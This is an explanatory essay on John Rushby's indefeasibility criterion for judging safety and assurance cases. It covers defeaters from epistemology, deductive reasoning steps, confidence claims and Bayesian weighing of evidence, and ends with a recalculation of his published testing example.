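# John Rushby's indefeasibility criterion for judging assurance cases

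## What an assurance case is and when belief in it is justified

An assurance case is a documented argument that a system has some critical property, such as safety or security. It consists of a claim about the system, evidence about the system's design, construction and testing, and a structured argument that the evidence establishes the claim. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the case a safety case. Between 2015 and 2017, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, worked out how people should read such a case and when they should accept it. He concluded that the case should be *indefeasible*, a term from the philosophy of knowledge which means roughly that nothing we could still learn would change our verdict on it.

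### Claim, evidence and argument

The explicit argument is the newest of the three parts. Early safety laws prescribed particular remedies. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. The law that followed required at least two outlets for every seam. Such rules guard against accidents that have already happened. Later standards left the engineering to the developers and specified the evidence they had to produce. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) traces the explicit argument to British nuclear engineers of the late 1970s. They had to write a safety case for an American reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system, but the narrative reports of the time had no good way to cover computers. So they began to require an argument explaining how the evidence met the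 safety goals.

DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidelines for assuring civil aircraft software, still mostly specifies what evidence developers must produce. RTCA, a body that advises the US Federal Aviation Administration, issued it in 2011. For Level A software, whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing, developers must meet all 71 of its "objectives", and people independent of the development team must do the work for 33 of them. For Level D software, whose failure would be minor, developers must meet only 26 objectives, 5 of them with independence.

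Committees chose these 71 objectives in meetings, partly by carrying them over from earlier editions, and did not write down their reasons. The results have been good. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, reports that nobody had traced an aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, though flawed requirements, which other guidelines cover, had played a part in some. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, he still held that no catastrophic failure had come from software assured to Level A. As far as anyone knew, the software had met its requirements and the requirements were wrong. But this record does not show why the objectives work, which matters when a developer wants to do something new. DO-178C allows alternative methods if the applicant supplies a rationale for them, and the applicant must do this without a stated rationale for the standard's own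 objectives.

Rushby tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind the section of DO-178C on reviewing the high-level requirements for a piece of software. The unstated claim seems to be that these requirements correctly represent what the wider system needs from the software. Two of the section's seven objectives appear to cover this claim between them: everything the system needs is in the software requirements, and nothing else is. Just trying to write the argument down revealed that one of these two is ambiguous, since its title suggests tracing the software requirements back to the system's, while its text suggests tracing in the other direction. He had to guess at the purpose of the other five objectives. He did not intend this as a criticism of DO-178C, which nobody had drafted as an argument.

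A toy example from Rushby shows what an explicit argument adds. The claim is that some software is correct. One item of evidence is a set of test results, and another describes how the testers chose the tests and how much of the program they covered. Together these support the claim that the testing was adequate, which is a subclaim because it helps support the claim above it. Someone could accept this and still object that the aircraft might be flying a different version of the software, so the case also includes version-management records to show that the deployed software is the software that was tested. Each step of the argument includes a written justification for inferring its claim from the evidence or subclaims below it. If the three items of evidence were only listed, the reader would have to work out what the version records were for.

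### How much justification is enough?

The UK Ministry of Defence asks for a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but these words give little guidance to the person who must decide whether to accept it. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) sets aside the first two as apparently subjective and looks for a precise meaning for the third. He prefers the word "sound" because logicians already use "valid" in a narrower sense, in which an argument can be valid even though its premises are false.

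What the judge would like to have is the truth. In the 2017 chapter Rushby divides the hope that a system will do what its customer wants into four claims:

- the requirements capture what the customer intends;
- the assumptions describe the world correctly;
- the specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions;
- the implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions.

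We want to know that all four are true, but truth, he writes, is "known only to the omniscient". The rest of us have better or worse reasons for our beliefs. The judge must therefore decide what justification is enough, and philosophers have long studied a closely related question.

### The stopped clock

The traditional account of knowledge, which goes back to Plato, is justified true belief. You know something if it is true, you believe it, and you have good reason to believe it. But a person can meet all three conditions by luck, without knowing the thing.

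Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Looking at a clock is a respectable way to form a belief about the time, yet most people would hesitate to say that she knows the time, since a glance ten minutes later would have misled her. The example comes from Bertrand Russell's *Human Knowledge*, published in 1948. Rushby cites that book but wrongly dates the example to 1912. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases with the same structure in a three-page paper that has been cited over 3,000 times, often by papers that present further variants. Rushby describes the common pattern as bad luck followed by good luck. In Alice's case, the clock has stopped, which ought to make her wrong, but it happens to have stopped at the right moment.

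An engineer will probably blame Alice. If this were an assurance case, a reviewer would fault her for not considering that the clock might be faulty and not looking for a second source. Many philosophers responded similarly, keeping the three conditions but trying to tighten "justified". Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1929 that the justification should come from a reliable process, but that requires defining "reliable". Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed a different repair in their 1969 paper *Knowledge: Undefeated Justified True Belief*, and Peter Klein (1971) and Marshall Swain (1974) also worked on this approach.

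The central notion is the *defeater*, which Rushby defines as a claim that would leave our original belief without justification if we came to accept it. "That clock has stopped" is a defeater for Alice's belief about the time. A justified belief is indefeasible if it has no defeaters. Alice's belief has one, so on this account she does not know the time, which is the answer most people want. For engineers, Rushby compares a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system.

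### Tom Grabit and his mother

Lehrer and Paxson themselves raised a problem with this repair. In their example, we see someone who looks just like Tom Grabit steal a book from the library, and we conclude that Tom stole a book. Unknown to us, Tom's mother claims that he is away on a trip and that his identical twin is in the library. If we heard this, we could no longer rely on what we saw. Her testimony is therefore a defeater, and on the definition just given, we do not know that Tom stole the book.

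It then turns out that the mother has dementia. Tom is not away, he has no brother, and he did steal the book. Our original reason for believing it, that we saw him, was good all along, and it seems wrong that a confused remark we never heard should deprive us of knowledge. The natural fix is to let a belief have defeaters as long as something defeats each of them. The mother's dementia defeats her testimony, so our belief survives. But further information might defeat the diagnosis (perhaps the doctor mixed up two patients). The definition then has to cover defeaters of defeaters of defeaters, and it is not obvious where this stops.

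Philosophers have kept trying to repair or refute the definition, but Rushby prefers at this point to "part company with epistemology", the philosophical study of knowledge, because certification has a different aim. Much of the ingenuity in Gettier's cases and their successors goes into constructing a poorly justified belief that turns out to be true. A philosopher needs to know whether such a belief counts as knowledge, but someone certifying an aircraft should reject a case if its justification is poor, even if the aircraft would have flown safely by luck. Rushby keeps the idea of indefeasibility as a criterion for when a belief is justified well enough.

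This seems a reasonable place to stop the regress. The regress still arises in engineering, where a reviewer raises a doubt, the developer answers it, and somebody may doubt the answer. But people in a certification process can stop when they agree that the answer holds.

### What changes in the borrowing

The criterion that arrives in engineering differs from the one that left philosophy, and the differences affect how much an "indefeasible" verdict is worth.

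Lehrer and Paxson treat indefeasibility as a condition for knowledge, in addition to truth. Rushby cannot use truth as a condition, because no one judging an assurance case can check it. He instead uses indefeasibility as the standard for justified belief, and treats justified belief as the best available approach to truth.

The two versions also differ in what counts as a defeater. In the philosophers' version, a defeater must be true, but nobody needs to have thought of it. Alice's clock has in fact stopped, so she lacks knowledge, however carefully she reasoned. Rushby's wording doesn't require a defeater to be true. Taken literally, it would make hardly any belief indefeasible, since "that clock has stopped" would undermine the belief of someone looking at a working clock if they came to believe it. It is clear enough from how he uses the idea that he means developers should consider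 each such claim, true or false, and the case should record why it is false or does no harm.

Rushby's largest change to the philosophers' test is a relaxation he adds in parentheses. He first requires that no new information exist that could make us give up our belief in the case, then adds "or, more realistically, we cannot imagine any". The relaxed test depends on what the assessor can imagine rather than on what information exists. Suppose Alice has the same evidence as before and the same stopped clock in front of her, but she grew up in a town where no clock had ever stopped, and it has never occurred to her that one could. She still fails the philosophers' test, but she passes the relaxed one because she cannot imagine what is wrong. Similarly, two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same assurance case only because one of them had worked on a similar system that failed.

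The 2017 chapter includes a gloss adapted from the philosopher John Barker: if your belief is indefeasibly justified, "what you don't know can't hurt you". This is true under the strict criterion but not under the relaxed one, where something you don't know can hurt you if you also failed to think of it. Rushby also finds support in Charles Sanders Peirce, who identified truth with the belief that endless investigation would tend towards. One paraphrase of Peirce uses the word "indefeasible" for what inquiry would never defeat, however far we took it. This support is limited in a similar way, because an assurance case has to be finished by some date, and the inquiry behind it ends then.

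Rushby concedes in the 2017 chapter that, strictly speaking, an assurance case can only strongly suggest that its claim is true, because we are not omniscient. He argues that the indefeasibility criterion is useful because it is so hard to meet. It obliges developers to make the case that they have thought of everything, whereas a weaker standard would let them stop early. This is a good argument for requiring developers to search for defeaters, but the search can't guarantee that none remain. Its quality also depends on who does it, which is one reason Rushby wants independent reviewers to look for defeaters too.

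Meeting the criterion could also be expensive, because a developer who must consider every potential defeater could spend a great deal on ones that turn out not to matter. Rushby replies that if a case is indefeasible, people can dismiss a new objection quickly because the recorded justification already contains the answer. This may well be true of a finished case, but it does little to address the cost of producing one.

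### The order in which the ideas came

Rushby's rules for arguments largely came before the philosophy, although the 2020 paper, read alone, could easily suggest that he derived them from it. In his 2015 report, he already recommends that the steps linking claims to subclaims be deductive, meaning that the subclaims, if true, guarantee the claim. His reasons there are practical, chiefly that a reviewer then knows exactly what to check and can check one step at a time. He calls the proposal "radical" and leaves open whether it is feasible in practice. He also includes defeaters as a way for reviewers to probe a case, but he does not use indefeasibility as the criterion for accepting one. He calls an argument sound once its logic is valid and its evidence is weighty enough.

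Rushby introduced the criterion in a paper for a workshop at Shonan, Japan, in November 2016. He credits that paper in a chapter based on his 2016 lectures at the Marktoberdorf summer school, but the chapter was published first, in October 2017. The workshop paper appeared in July 2020, in a version that must have been written after the workshop because it discusses the 737 MAX.

Rushby treats the practical reasons for deductive steps as reinforcing the derivation from indefeasibility, although they came before it. A reader who rejects the philosophical argument, including the example of Alice and Tom Grabit, could therefore still have grounds to insist on deductive steps, but not to require that nobody can think of anything missing.

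### What the judge has to check

A case can let its judge down in two ways. The evidence may be too weak, as when there are too few tests. Or something may be wrong or missing in the argument, as when nobody asked whether the tested software is the software on the aircraft. More tests of the wrong version would not help. Rushby therefore sets one standard for the strength of the evidence and another for the completeness of the case. His wording of the full definition varies a little within the 2020 paper. The longest version, near the end, adds a condition on the checking itself. For a case to be sound, on that version:

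1. The argument is valid: wherever subclaims support a claim, the truth of the subclaims guarantees the truth of the claim.
2. Wherever evidence supports a subclaim, the weight of that evidence (how well it separates the subclaim from its negation) crosses a threshold.
3. The case is indefeasible: there is no new information, or none that we can imagine, that would make us retract our belief in it.
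4. The three judgments above have withstood challenge from people trying to overturn them.

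## Checking the reasoning steps

To see whether an argument is valid, a judge has to look at its logic apart from its evidence. Developers often mix the two in a single step, so Rushby begins by separating them.

### Simple form

In Rushby's toy example about software correctness, the top step rests on both a subclaim (the software is adequately tested) and an item of evidence (the version-management records). The judge might check the records by asking who kept them and whether anyone could have loaded a different version afterwards, but has to reason about whether correctness follows from the subclaim and the evidence.

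The remedy is to put a new subclaim between the version records and the top claim:

- **Claim:** the software is correct.
  - **Subclaim:** the software is adequately tested.
    - *Evidence:* test results, and a description of how the testers chose the tests and how much they covered.
  - **New subclaim:** the deployed software is the software that the testers tested.
    - *Evidence:* version-management records.

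The argument is now in *simple form*, where each step rests either on subclaims alone (a *reasoning step*) or on evidence alone (an *evidential step*). Developers can convert any argument to this form, and Rushby notes that an algorithm could do the conversion.

Items of evidence add up, since each supports its subclaim to some degree. Subclaims don't add up in this way. All of them must be true, and together they must guarantee the claim above them. A reasoning step therefore has the form

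p1 AND p2 AND … AND pn IMPLIES c

where the p's are the subclaims and c is the claim. The judge's test is whether the subclaims could all be true and the claim still be false.

The toy example fails this test if we apply it strictly, because tests sample only some of the ways a program can run, so adequately tested software can still contain faults. One repair is to change the first subclaim to "the tested software is correct". If the deployed software is the same, it must be correct too. The doubt about whether tests can show correctness then moves to the evidential step, where the judge must decide whether the tests are strong enough to support that subclaim. They may well not be, and Rushby says that a real case would involve more than testing.

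### Why the subclaims must imply the claim

Most writers on assurance cases ask only that the subclaims strongly suggest the claim. In *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015), Rushby argues against this by asking what would turn such a step into a deductive one. Take the step

p1 AND p2 AND … AND pn SUGGESTS c

and suppose that some missing assumption, a, would close the gap:

a AND p1 AND p2 AND … AND pn IMPLIES c

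An inductive step is a fallacy if we cannot imagine an assumption a that, added to the premises, would make the conclusion follow deductively. If we can imagine one, our doubt about the step is really doubt about a. We should add a to the argument if we know what it is. If we don't, we cannot say how much doubt it represents, so nobody can measure the doubt in a step that remains inductive.

This works well for assumptions that we can name, but less well for others. We can know that steps of a certain kind tend to leave something out without knowing what a particular step leaves out. If one in twenty past hazard lists had missed a serious hazard, for example, we would have a rough estimate of the doubt about the next list. Rushby himself counts the historical effectiveness of a hazard analysis method as evidence. The doubt is therefore sometimes measurable, but anyone who can measure it has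 some grounds for the estimate, and could add those grounds to the case as evidence for an explicit subclaim.

Rushby also makes a practical argument for deductive steps. Assurance cases are too large for anyone to take in whole, so reviewers need to work on one piece at a time. Rushby says deductive steps let them do this, by checking whether each step's subclaims imply its claim and whether each claim means the same thing where the developers establish it and where they use it. A reviewer of an inductive step must believe either that the gap is insignificant, in which case the developers could have called the step deductive, or that another part of the case deals with it, in which case the reviewer cannot judge the step alone. This leaves out a third possibility, that the gap matters and nothing else covers it, but the risk is acceptable anyway. A reviewer who believes this needs some estimate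 of the gap, which brings back the problem of the missing assumption.

There is some evidence that reviewers need help checking reasoning steps. Greenwell and colleagues examined three published assurance cases and found fallacies in all of them, and Rushby points out that different reviewers found different ones. Rushby expects deductive framing to make fallacies rarer and easier to spot, but the study could not test this because none of the three cases used it.

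Computers can do only part of this checking. A theorem prover can confirm that the steps fit together and that the argument is not circular, but it cannot confirm that a step is true of the world. Rushby compares a bad reasoning step to the premise "all men are blue-eyed". A prover would accept the inference from this premise and "Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is blue-eyed" because the logic is valid, and only someone who knows about men can reject the premise.

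The indefeasibility criterion later supplied a further argument against leaving gaps between subclaims and the claim they support. Such a gap leaves room for a defeater. In his slides for *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases*, Rushby writes, "Defeasible cases have gaps of unknown size". The criterion requires that no information we can imagine would change our verdict, so we cannot knowingly leave such a gap open.

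### Confidence claims

Developers uneasy about an inductive step often add *confidence claims*, which strengthen the argument if true but are not strictly needed for it. When Rushby first reconstructed the DO-178C argument about high-level requirements, he had to guess the purpose of five objectives, and he treated these as confidence claims.

One of the five checks is that the high-level requirements are compatible with the target computer. Rushby illustrates its value with an example from the Space Shuttle. Engineers proposed a new algorithm for choosing which three jets to fire to rotate the craft, and the system requirements specified it as a triply nested loop. Many months into the work, the team discovered that the shuttle's old computers could not run such a loop in the few milliseconds available. Checking compatibility early would have saved a lot of trouble. However, high-level requirements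 that contained the loop could still have represented the system requirements perfectly, so the check does little to support the claim that they do.

Rushby objects to confidence claims in reasoning steps because it is unclear what they contribute. Some are really assumptions that rule out circumstances in which the step would fail, and the developer should add these as ordinary subclaims. Others explain why the subclaims imply the claim and belong in the written justification for the step. He sees no clear logical role for the rest. Developers cannot tell when a step has enough of them, so they are tempted to keep adding more "just in case".

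Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly, John Knight and Patrick Graydon had complained about the same clutter in 2011. They proposed moving the confidence claims out of the main safety argument and into a separate one, which developers would attach at marked points to the main argument's inferences, statements of context and items of evidence. Rushby agrees that confidence claims should leave the main argument, and he accepts the ones attached to evidence, where support can add up, but he rejects the others. He thinks that reasons for believing an inference should form a narrative, and that a statement of context only defines terms, so there is nothing to be confident about. He also complains that Hawkins and colleagues give no guidance on how much the confidence claims contribute.

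This last complaint also applies in part to Rushby's own method, because the reviewer must still decide when the narrative justification for each deductive step is convincing enough. But the reviewer at least has a definite question to answer, and a single counterexample is enough to reject the step.

### Toulmin's model

Many papers on assurance cases cite the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1958 book *The Uses of Argument* influenced the pioneers of the field. Toulmin thought that formal logic favoured certainty and neglected the way people usually argue. In one of his examples, scarcely any Swedes are Roman Catholics and Peterson is a Swede, so almost certainly Peterson is not a Roman Catholic. In his model, "almost certainly" is the qualifier, the rule that connects the grounds to the claim is the warrant, support for that rule is the backing, and exceptions to it are the rebuttal.

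Rushby regards Toulmin's influence as unfortunate. In classical logic, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion, whatever the argument is about, so people can check the reasoning separately from the subject matter. Rushby thinks Toulmin gave up this separation. That may make sense in ethics or aesthetics, where people disagree about basic principles, but in engineering the doubts concern our knowledge of the world, and he sees no reason to change logic because of them.

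Rushby's approach is closer to Toulmin's than this suggests. Rushby compares Toulmin's rebuttal to a negated assumption, and he recommends that any case with inductive steps use qualifiers to mark them. He and Toulmin differ mainly over where to put the qualifier "almost certainly". In Rushby's scheme, the figures on Swedish religion would be evidence for the subclaim that Peterson is not a Roman Catholic. Someone would have to decide whether the figures were strong enough to support it. If they were, the subclaim would count as true in the rest of the argument.

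### Making a step deductive

Many reasoning steps go from claims about a system's parts to a claim about the whole system. Whether this works depends on the claim. For example, an aeroplane can be unsafe even if its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe.

Rushby gives a timing example in which the reasoning step succeeds. A system must respond within 10 milliseconds, and its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. These times add up to 9 milliseconds, but the claim does not follow without assumptions about how the mechanism that joins the subsystems behaves. Rushby does not spell these out, but it would be enough that each subsystem runs once per response and that the joining mechanism adds at most 1 millisecond in total. With these as extra subclaims, the step is simple arithmetic. In more complicated cases, engineers may need a formal model to show that the subclaims are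 sufficient.

Logically, such assumptions are ordinary subclaims, because "if a holds, then p implies c" is equivalent to "a and p together imply c". The only complication is that some subclaims make no sense unless another is true. For example, a statement about x/y makes no sense if y is zero. Rushby therefore asks the judge to read subclaims from left to right, assuming at each one that the earlier ones are true. The fixed order prevents two subclaims from relying on each other.

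Engineers can list a system's subsystems because they designed it, but they have no such guarantee that a list of hazards is complete. A typical reasoning step argues that the design eliminates or adequately mitigates hazards 1 to n, and concludes that it deals with all hazards. Rushby adds a subclaim that hazards 1 to n are the only hazards, which makes the step deductive. This is his answer to critics who might call the step inherently inductive. The judge's doubts then shift to the hazard analysis that supports the new subclaim.

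Even with this subclaim, a step can fail. Rushby works through an example from the published standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing assurance cases as diagrams. In this example, the only hazards are H1, H2 and H3. The developers have eliminated H1, the probability of H2 is below one in a million per year, and the probability of H3 is below one in a thousand per year. Rushby labels the step deductive, then points out that it isn't, because it ignores combinations of hazards. H2 and H3 together might be disastrous even if each is tolerable alone. He still considers the label useful because it gives reviewers a greater obligation to find such oversights.

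### Looking for a defeater

A judge can test a step that looks deductive by imagining a situation in which the claim is false and checking whether at least one subclaim rules it out. Rushby tries this on the DO-178C claim that the high-level requirements correctly represent the system requirements and add nothing to them. Its two subclaims are that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements and are traceable to them.

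The high-level requirements might specify some behaviour that the system requirements do not cover. The software would then have an unintended function, and the claim would be false. Compliance does not rule this out, since it concerns only what the system requirements cover. Whether the reasoning step holds therefore depends on the meaning of "traceable", which Rushby had already found ambiguous.

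Suppose traceability means that every explicit condition in the high-level requirements traces back to a condition in the system requirements. This check can miss behaviour introduced by an ELSE clause, which some specification languages may allow and which defines what to do when none of the listed conditions holds. For instance, the system requirements might specify only that the display shows the altitude when the altitude signal is valid. The high-level requirements might read "IF the signal is valid, show the altitude, ELSE show the last valid altitude." The condition "the signal is valid" traces back to the system requirements. But those requirements don't call for showing an old altitude as if it were current, and that behaviour has no explicit condition for a reviewer to trace.

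The developers would then have to redefine "traceable" to cover default actions and re-examine the evidence that the requirements are traceable in this stronger sense, because more evidence for the old subclaim would not help.

### Does the doubt go away?

The most obvious objection is that engineers cannot list hazards they don't know about. If they have missed one, the subclaim "these are the only hazards" is false. The reasoning step is still valid, but it has a false premise, and the system is as dangerous as before. Adding the subclaim moves the doubt from the reasoning step to its premise without reducing it.

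Rushby accepts that the doubt moves to the subclaim, and says that it belongs there. Once the subclaim is explicit, the developers have to support it with evidence, which the judge can weigh. With an inductive step, nobody has to say how good the list of hazards is. Rushby concedes that weak evidence for a strong subclaim might seem no different from strong evidence for a weak subclaim that merely suggests the claim. He prefers the strong subclaim, partly for the pragmatic reason that there is a rigorous procedure for checking deductive steps and none for inductive ones.

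Subclaims strong enough to imply the claim may be hard to support, and a developer might do better with modest subclaims and good evidence. Rushby calls this choice a false dilemma, because neither argument would be satisfactory. If the developers cannot find a better argument, they should change the system's design. That is a reasonable demand for a new aircraft, but much harder to meet for a system already in service.

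A more philosophical objection comes from Carl Hempel's work on "provisos" in scientific laws. For example, the law that a metal bar's change in length is proportional to its change in temperature is false if some unyielding material encases part of the bar, or if someone is hammering one end flat. The list of exceptions has no obvious end, so on Hempel's view even a law of physics supports only inductive conclusions. Other philosophers dispute this, but Rushby does not rely on them. He treats a missing proviso like a missing hazard, and says the developers should claim explicitly that their assumptions are sufficient and provide evidence for it. He values this commitment, which he sums up as "this is where we make our stand", but admits that some philosophers would call such a claim hubris.

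An assurance case has one advantage over a scientific law here because it concerns a particular system, so engineers can check that nothing encases *this* bar. The comparison with hazards is imperfect, however, because engineers have established methods of hazard analysis with track records. It is less clear what would count as evidence that the assumptions behind an arbitrary reasoning step are complete, beyond the opinion of experts who could not think of any more.

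The sharpest disagreement is over whether deductive arguments are possible at all. Rushby cites Marsha Chechik and colleagues (2019), and Cassano, Maibaum and Grigorova in the same volume as his own paper, for the view that complexity and uncertainty rule them out. He "emphatically" rejects this because he sees managing complexity and uncertainty as the whole point of an assurance case. But he does not think the conclusion of a case is certain either. He accepts the label "natural language deductivism", which the philosopher Trudy Govier coined to criticize people who treat everyday arguments as attempts at deduction. In this style of argument, the premises are only plausible, and so is whatever follows from them. Both sides can therefore agree that the final claim is uncertain, but they disagree about whether developers can confine all the uncertainty to the evidence. That depends on whether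 developers can find subclaims strong enough to imply the claim and specific enough to investigate.

### From proposal to practice

In 2015 Rushby thought only experiments could settle whether deductive steps improve or distort a case, and he suggested reworking some existing cases. He expected software cases to be the easier test, because their top claim is correctness rather than safety.

Rushby included the proposal in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto he wrote with Robin Bloomfield. It recommends that all reasoning steps eventually be deductive but accepts inductive ones while a system is in development. For software tools that expect deductive steps, it describes a placeholder, an extra claim that something is missing, with no evidence to support it. The placeholder makes the step formally deductive while showing that the work is unfinished. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System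 Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the arguments in cases built this way as predominantly deductive.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the approach to safety cases for advanced AI systems. In one step, three subclaims do not entail the claim above them. The repair requires a side-claim that amounts to "if these three subclaims are true, then so is the claim". The claim then follows from the three subclaims, joined with "and", by *modus ponens*, the rule that takes us from "A" and "if A then B" to "B".

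Anyone can make an argument valid, however bad it is, by adding a side-claim that the conclusion follows from the premises. A judge therefore learns very little from validity alone and has to examine what supports the side-claim. "These are the only hazards" is a better side-claim than a bare "if these, then that" because engineers can investigate it. The paper claims only that the approach helps people avoid basic mistakes, such as leaving an argument logically incomplete or making it too opaque to assess.

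These works adopt Rushby's proposal but do not test it. To test it, researchers would take an existing case with known flaws, rework it into deductive form without correcting the flaws, and give each version to a different group of reviewers to see which group found more of them.

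## Weighing the evidence

Once every reasoning step is deductive, the remaining doubt about a case lies in its evidential steps, which logic cannot settle. Engineers cannot observe directly that a program is correct, as they can measure a length, so they run tests, hold reviews and analyse the code, each of which gives a partial view. Rushby therefore asks the judge to weigh all the evidence for a subclaim together. If its combined weight passes some threshold, the subclaim becomes a "settled fact".

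### What to measure

Let C be the subclaim and E the evidence. The obvious quantity to estimate is P(C|E), the probability that C is true given E. This probability is subjective, meaning that it expresses how strongly someone believes C given E. In his 2015 paper, Rushby objects that even experts find it hard to estimate directly. It also depends on what the person believed before seeing the evidence, which could reflect ignorance or, in a court, prejudice.

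Rushby finds it easier to estimate P(E|C), the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. An engineer, for example, may have a fair idea how often a correct program would pass a given set of tests. The judge also needs P(E|¬C), the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way doesn't help the judge decide whether the claim is true.

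*Confirmation measures* compare these two probabilities. One comes from I. J. Good, who began working on the problem as a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park:

log( P(E|C) / P(E|¬C) )

John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed another in 1952:

( P(E|C) − P(E|¬C) ) / ( P(E|C) + P(E|¬C) )

Both measures are positive when the evidence favours the claim, zero when it favours neither side, and negative when it counts against the claim. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure runs from −1 to 1. Philosophers disagree about which is better, but the choice matters little to a judge because both depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so they always rank bodies of evidence in the same order.

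*Assurance 2.0* applies the idea informally to a test oracle, the means of deciding whether a test has passed. As evidence that the oracle is sound, engineers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. The requirements have since changed a little, and the validation doesn't show how the oracle handles the new ones. Without further information, Bloomfield and Rushby put the measure at zero. That seems too harsh. An oracle that worked badly for the old requirements would probably have failed the validation, and would probably work badly for the new ones too, so its success should count for something. Still, a reviewer who only asked whether P(C|E) was "high" might never have thought about the changed requirements.

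Rushby compares confirmation measures to the standard in criminal trials, where courts would rather acquit some guilty people than convict an innocent one. The comparison fails when the claim was very unlikely before the evidence came in. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, discuss a standard puzzle about a disease that 1% of people have. A test detects every case but also comes out positive for 10% of healthy people. For someone who tests positive, Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure is (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1), or 0.82. Yet that person has only about a 9% chance of having the disease, because healthy people with positive results outnumber sick ones by about ten to one. A judge who looked only at the measure could accept as fact a claim that is probably false.

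The judge therefore needs both quantities. Rushby thought in 2015 that the final decision should consider several measures, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also sees value in having experts look at more than one. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use a confirmation measure to check that the evidence can distinguish the claim from its negation, and then P(C|E) to express how confident we should be in the claim.

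### Which items belong together

Rushby recommends weighing items of evidence that depend on each other together, in a single evidential step. Independent items should each support their own subclaim, and a reasoning step should join the subclaims. For example, evidence about the quality of the test oracle belongs in the same step as the test results, which mean little without it. Version-management records can support a separate subclaim, because whether someone installed the right software has little to do with how good the tests were.

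Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Rushby says that it is not independent of testing, because success in one makes success in the other likely. He adds that people could treat the two as independent for software of extremely high quality, where each can be thought to examine different ways to fail among the few that remain.

His reason for calling them dependent applies to any two good items of evidence for the same claim. Each makes the other more likely, because both are likely if the claim is true. Their combined weight depends on whether they are still linked once we suppose that the claim is true, or that it is false. If the proof and the tests rely on the same mistaken specification, an incorrect system could easily pass both, and counting these as two separate successes would overstate their weight.

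Developers who want to add evidence should therefore look for something different from what they have. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 report derives this from the rules of probability. If E1 is the existing evidence and E2 the new item, then

P(C|E1 and E2) / P(C|E1) = P(E2|C and E1) / P(E2|E1)

The left side is the boost that E2 gives to the claim. The right side is large when E2 is unlikely given E1 alone but likely if C is also true. After a thousand successful tests, another hundred successes would be expected, so they would add little. A clean result from static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, could add more.

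### The testing example

Rushby uses a *Bayesian belief net* to weigh dependent items of evidence together. This is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and has arrows running to it from the nodes it depends on. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of those nodes' values. With suitable software, a user can fix the value of one node and see how the probabilities of the others change.

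Rushby's 2015 example, which he adapted from a net by Bev Littlewood and David Wright, starts with four nodes:

- **Specification:** this is correct with probability 99%.
- **System:** this is correct with probability 99% if the specification is correct, and 50% if it isn't.
- **Test oracle:** this is correct with probability 95% if the specification is correct, and 2% if it isn't.
- **Test result:** with a correct oracle, a correct system always passes and an incorrect one passes 5% of the time. With a bad oracle, these figures are 50% and 30%.

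In Rushby's model, only the test result is observable. An incorrect system would pass with probability 33.07%, and a correct one with probability 98.53%. He reports a Kemeny-Oppenheim measure of 0.49 and concludes that testing has "rather poor evidential weight" here. He attributes this partly to the oracle, which nobody has checked.

An oracle is hard to check directly, so Rushby adds a node, A, for an assessment of whether the specification is testable. DO-178C has a similar objective of ensuring that developers can verify each low-level requirement. A is "high" with probability 95% if the specification is correct and 20% if it isn't. The oracle now depends on A as well. If the specification is correct, the oracle is correct with probability 99% when A is high and 70% when A is low. If the specification is incorrect, these probabilities are 2% and 1%.

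In Rushby's published results, if developers go ahead with testing only when A is high, the probability that an incorrect system passes falls from 33.07% to 13.33%, and the measure rises from 0.49 to 0.76. The probability that a system is correct if it passes rises only slightly, from 99.49% to 99.85%.

### Redoing the sum

These results do not follow from the inputs Rushby printed. He describes the first run before introducing A, but the run matches his outputs only if A is already in the net with its value unknown. The four-node version, without A, would give a correct system a 97.26% chance of passing, not 98.53%.

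With A present but unobserved, the oracle is correct with probability 97.55% if the specification is correct and 1.2% if it isn't. About 66.4% of incorrect systems have a correct specification, so 65.2% of incorrect systems face a correct oracle and 34.8% face a bad one. The probability that an incorrect system passes is therefore

0.652 × 0.05 + 0.348 × 0.30 = 0.137

This is 13.70%, far below the published 33.07%. To get the published figure, we have to replace the 30% with 6/7 (85.7%), which also reproduces his other outputs. A typing error may explain this. If someone entered 30 for "pass" and 5 for "fail", and the software rescaled them to add up to one, the pass rate would become 6/7. Rushby probably didn't intend this value, because a bad oracle would then pass incorrect systems more often than correct ones, and a pass from it would be evidence against the system. Bloomfield and Rushby's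 2025 report reprints the 30% and the outputs that don't match it, but leaves out the Kemeny-Oppenheim figures.

The table compares the published results with a recalculation from the printed 30%, keeping A in the net throughout.

| | Published, A unknown | Published, A high | Recalculated, A unknown | Recalculated, A high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.33% | 13.70% | 7.58% |
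| Correct system passes | 98.53% | 99.45% | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Kemeny-Oppenheim measure | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| System is correct if it passes | 99.49% | 99.85% | 99.79% | 99.91% |
| System is correct if it fails | 59.21% | 36.33% | 52.96% | 34.86% |

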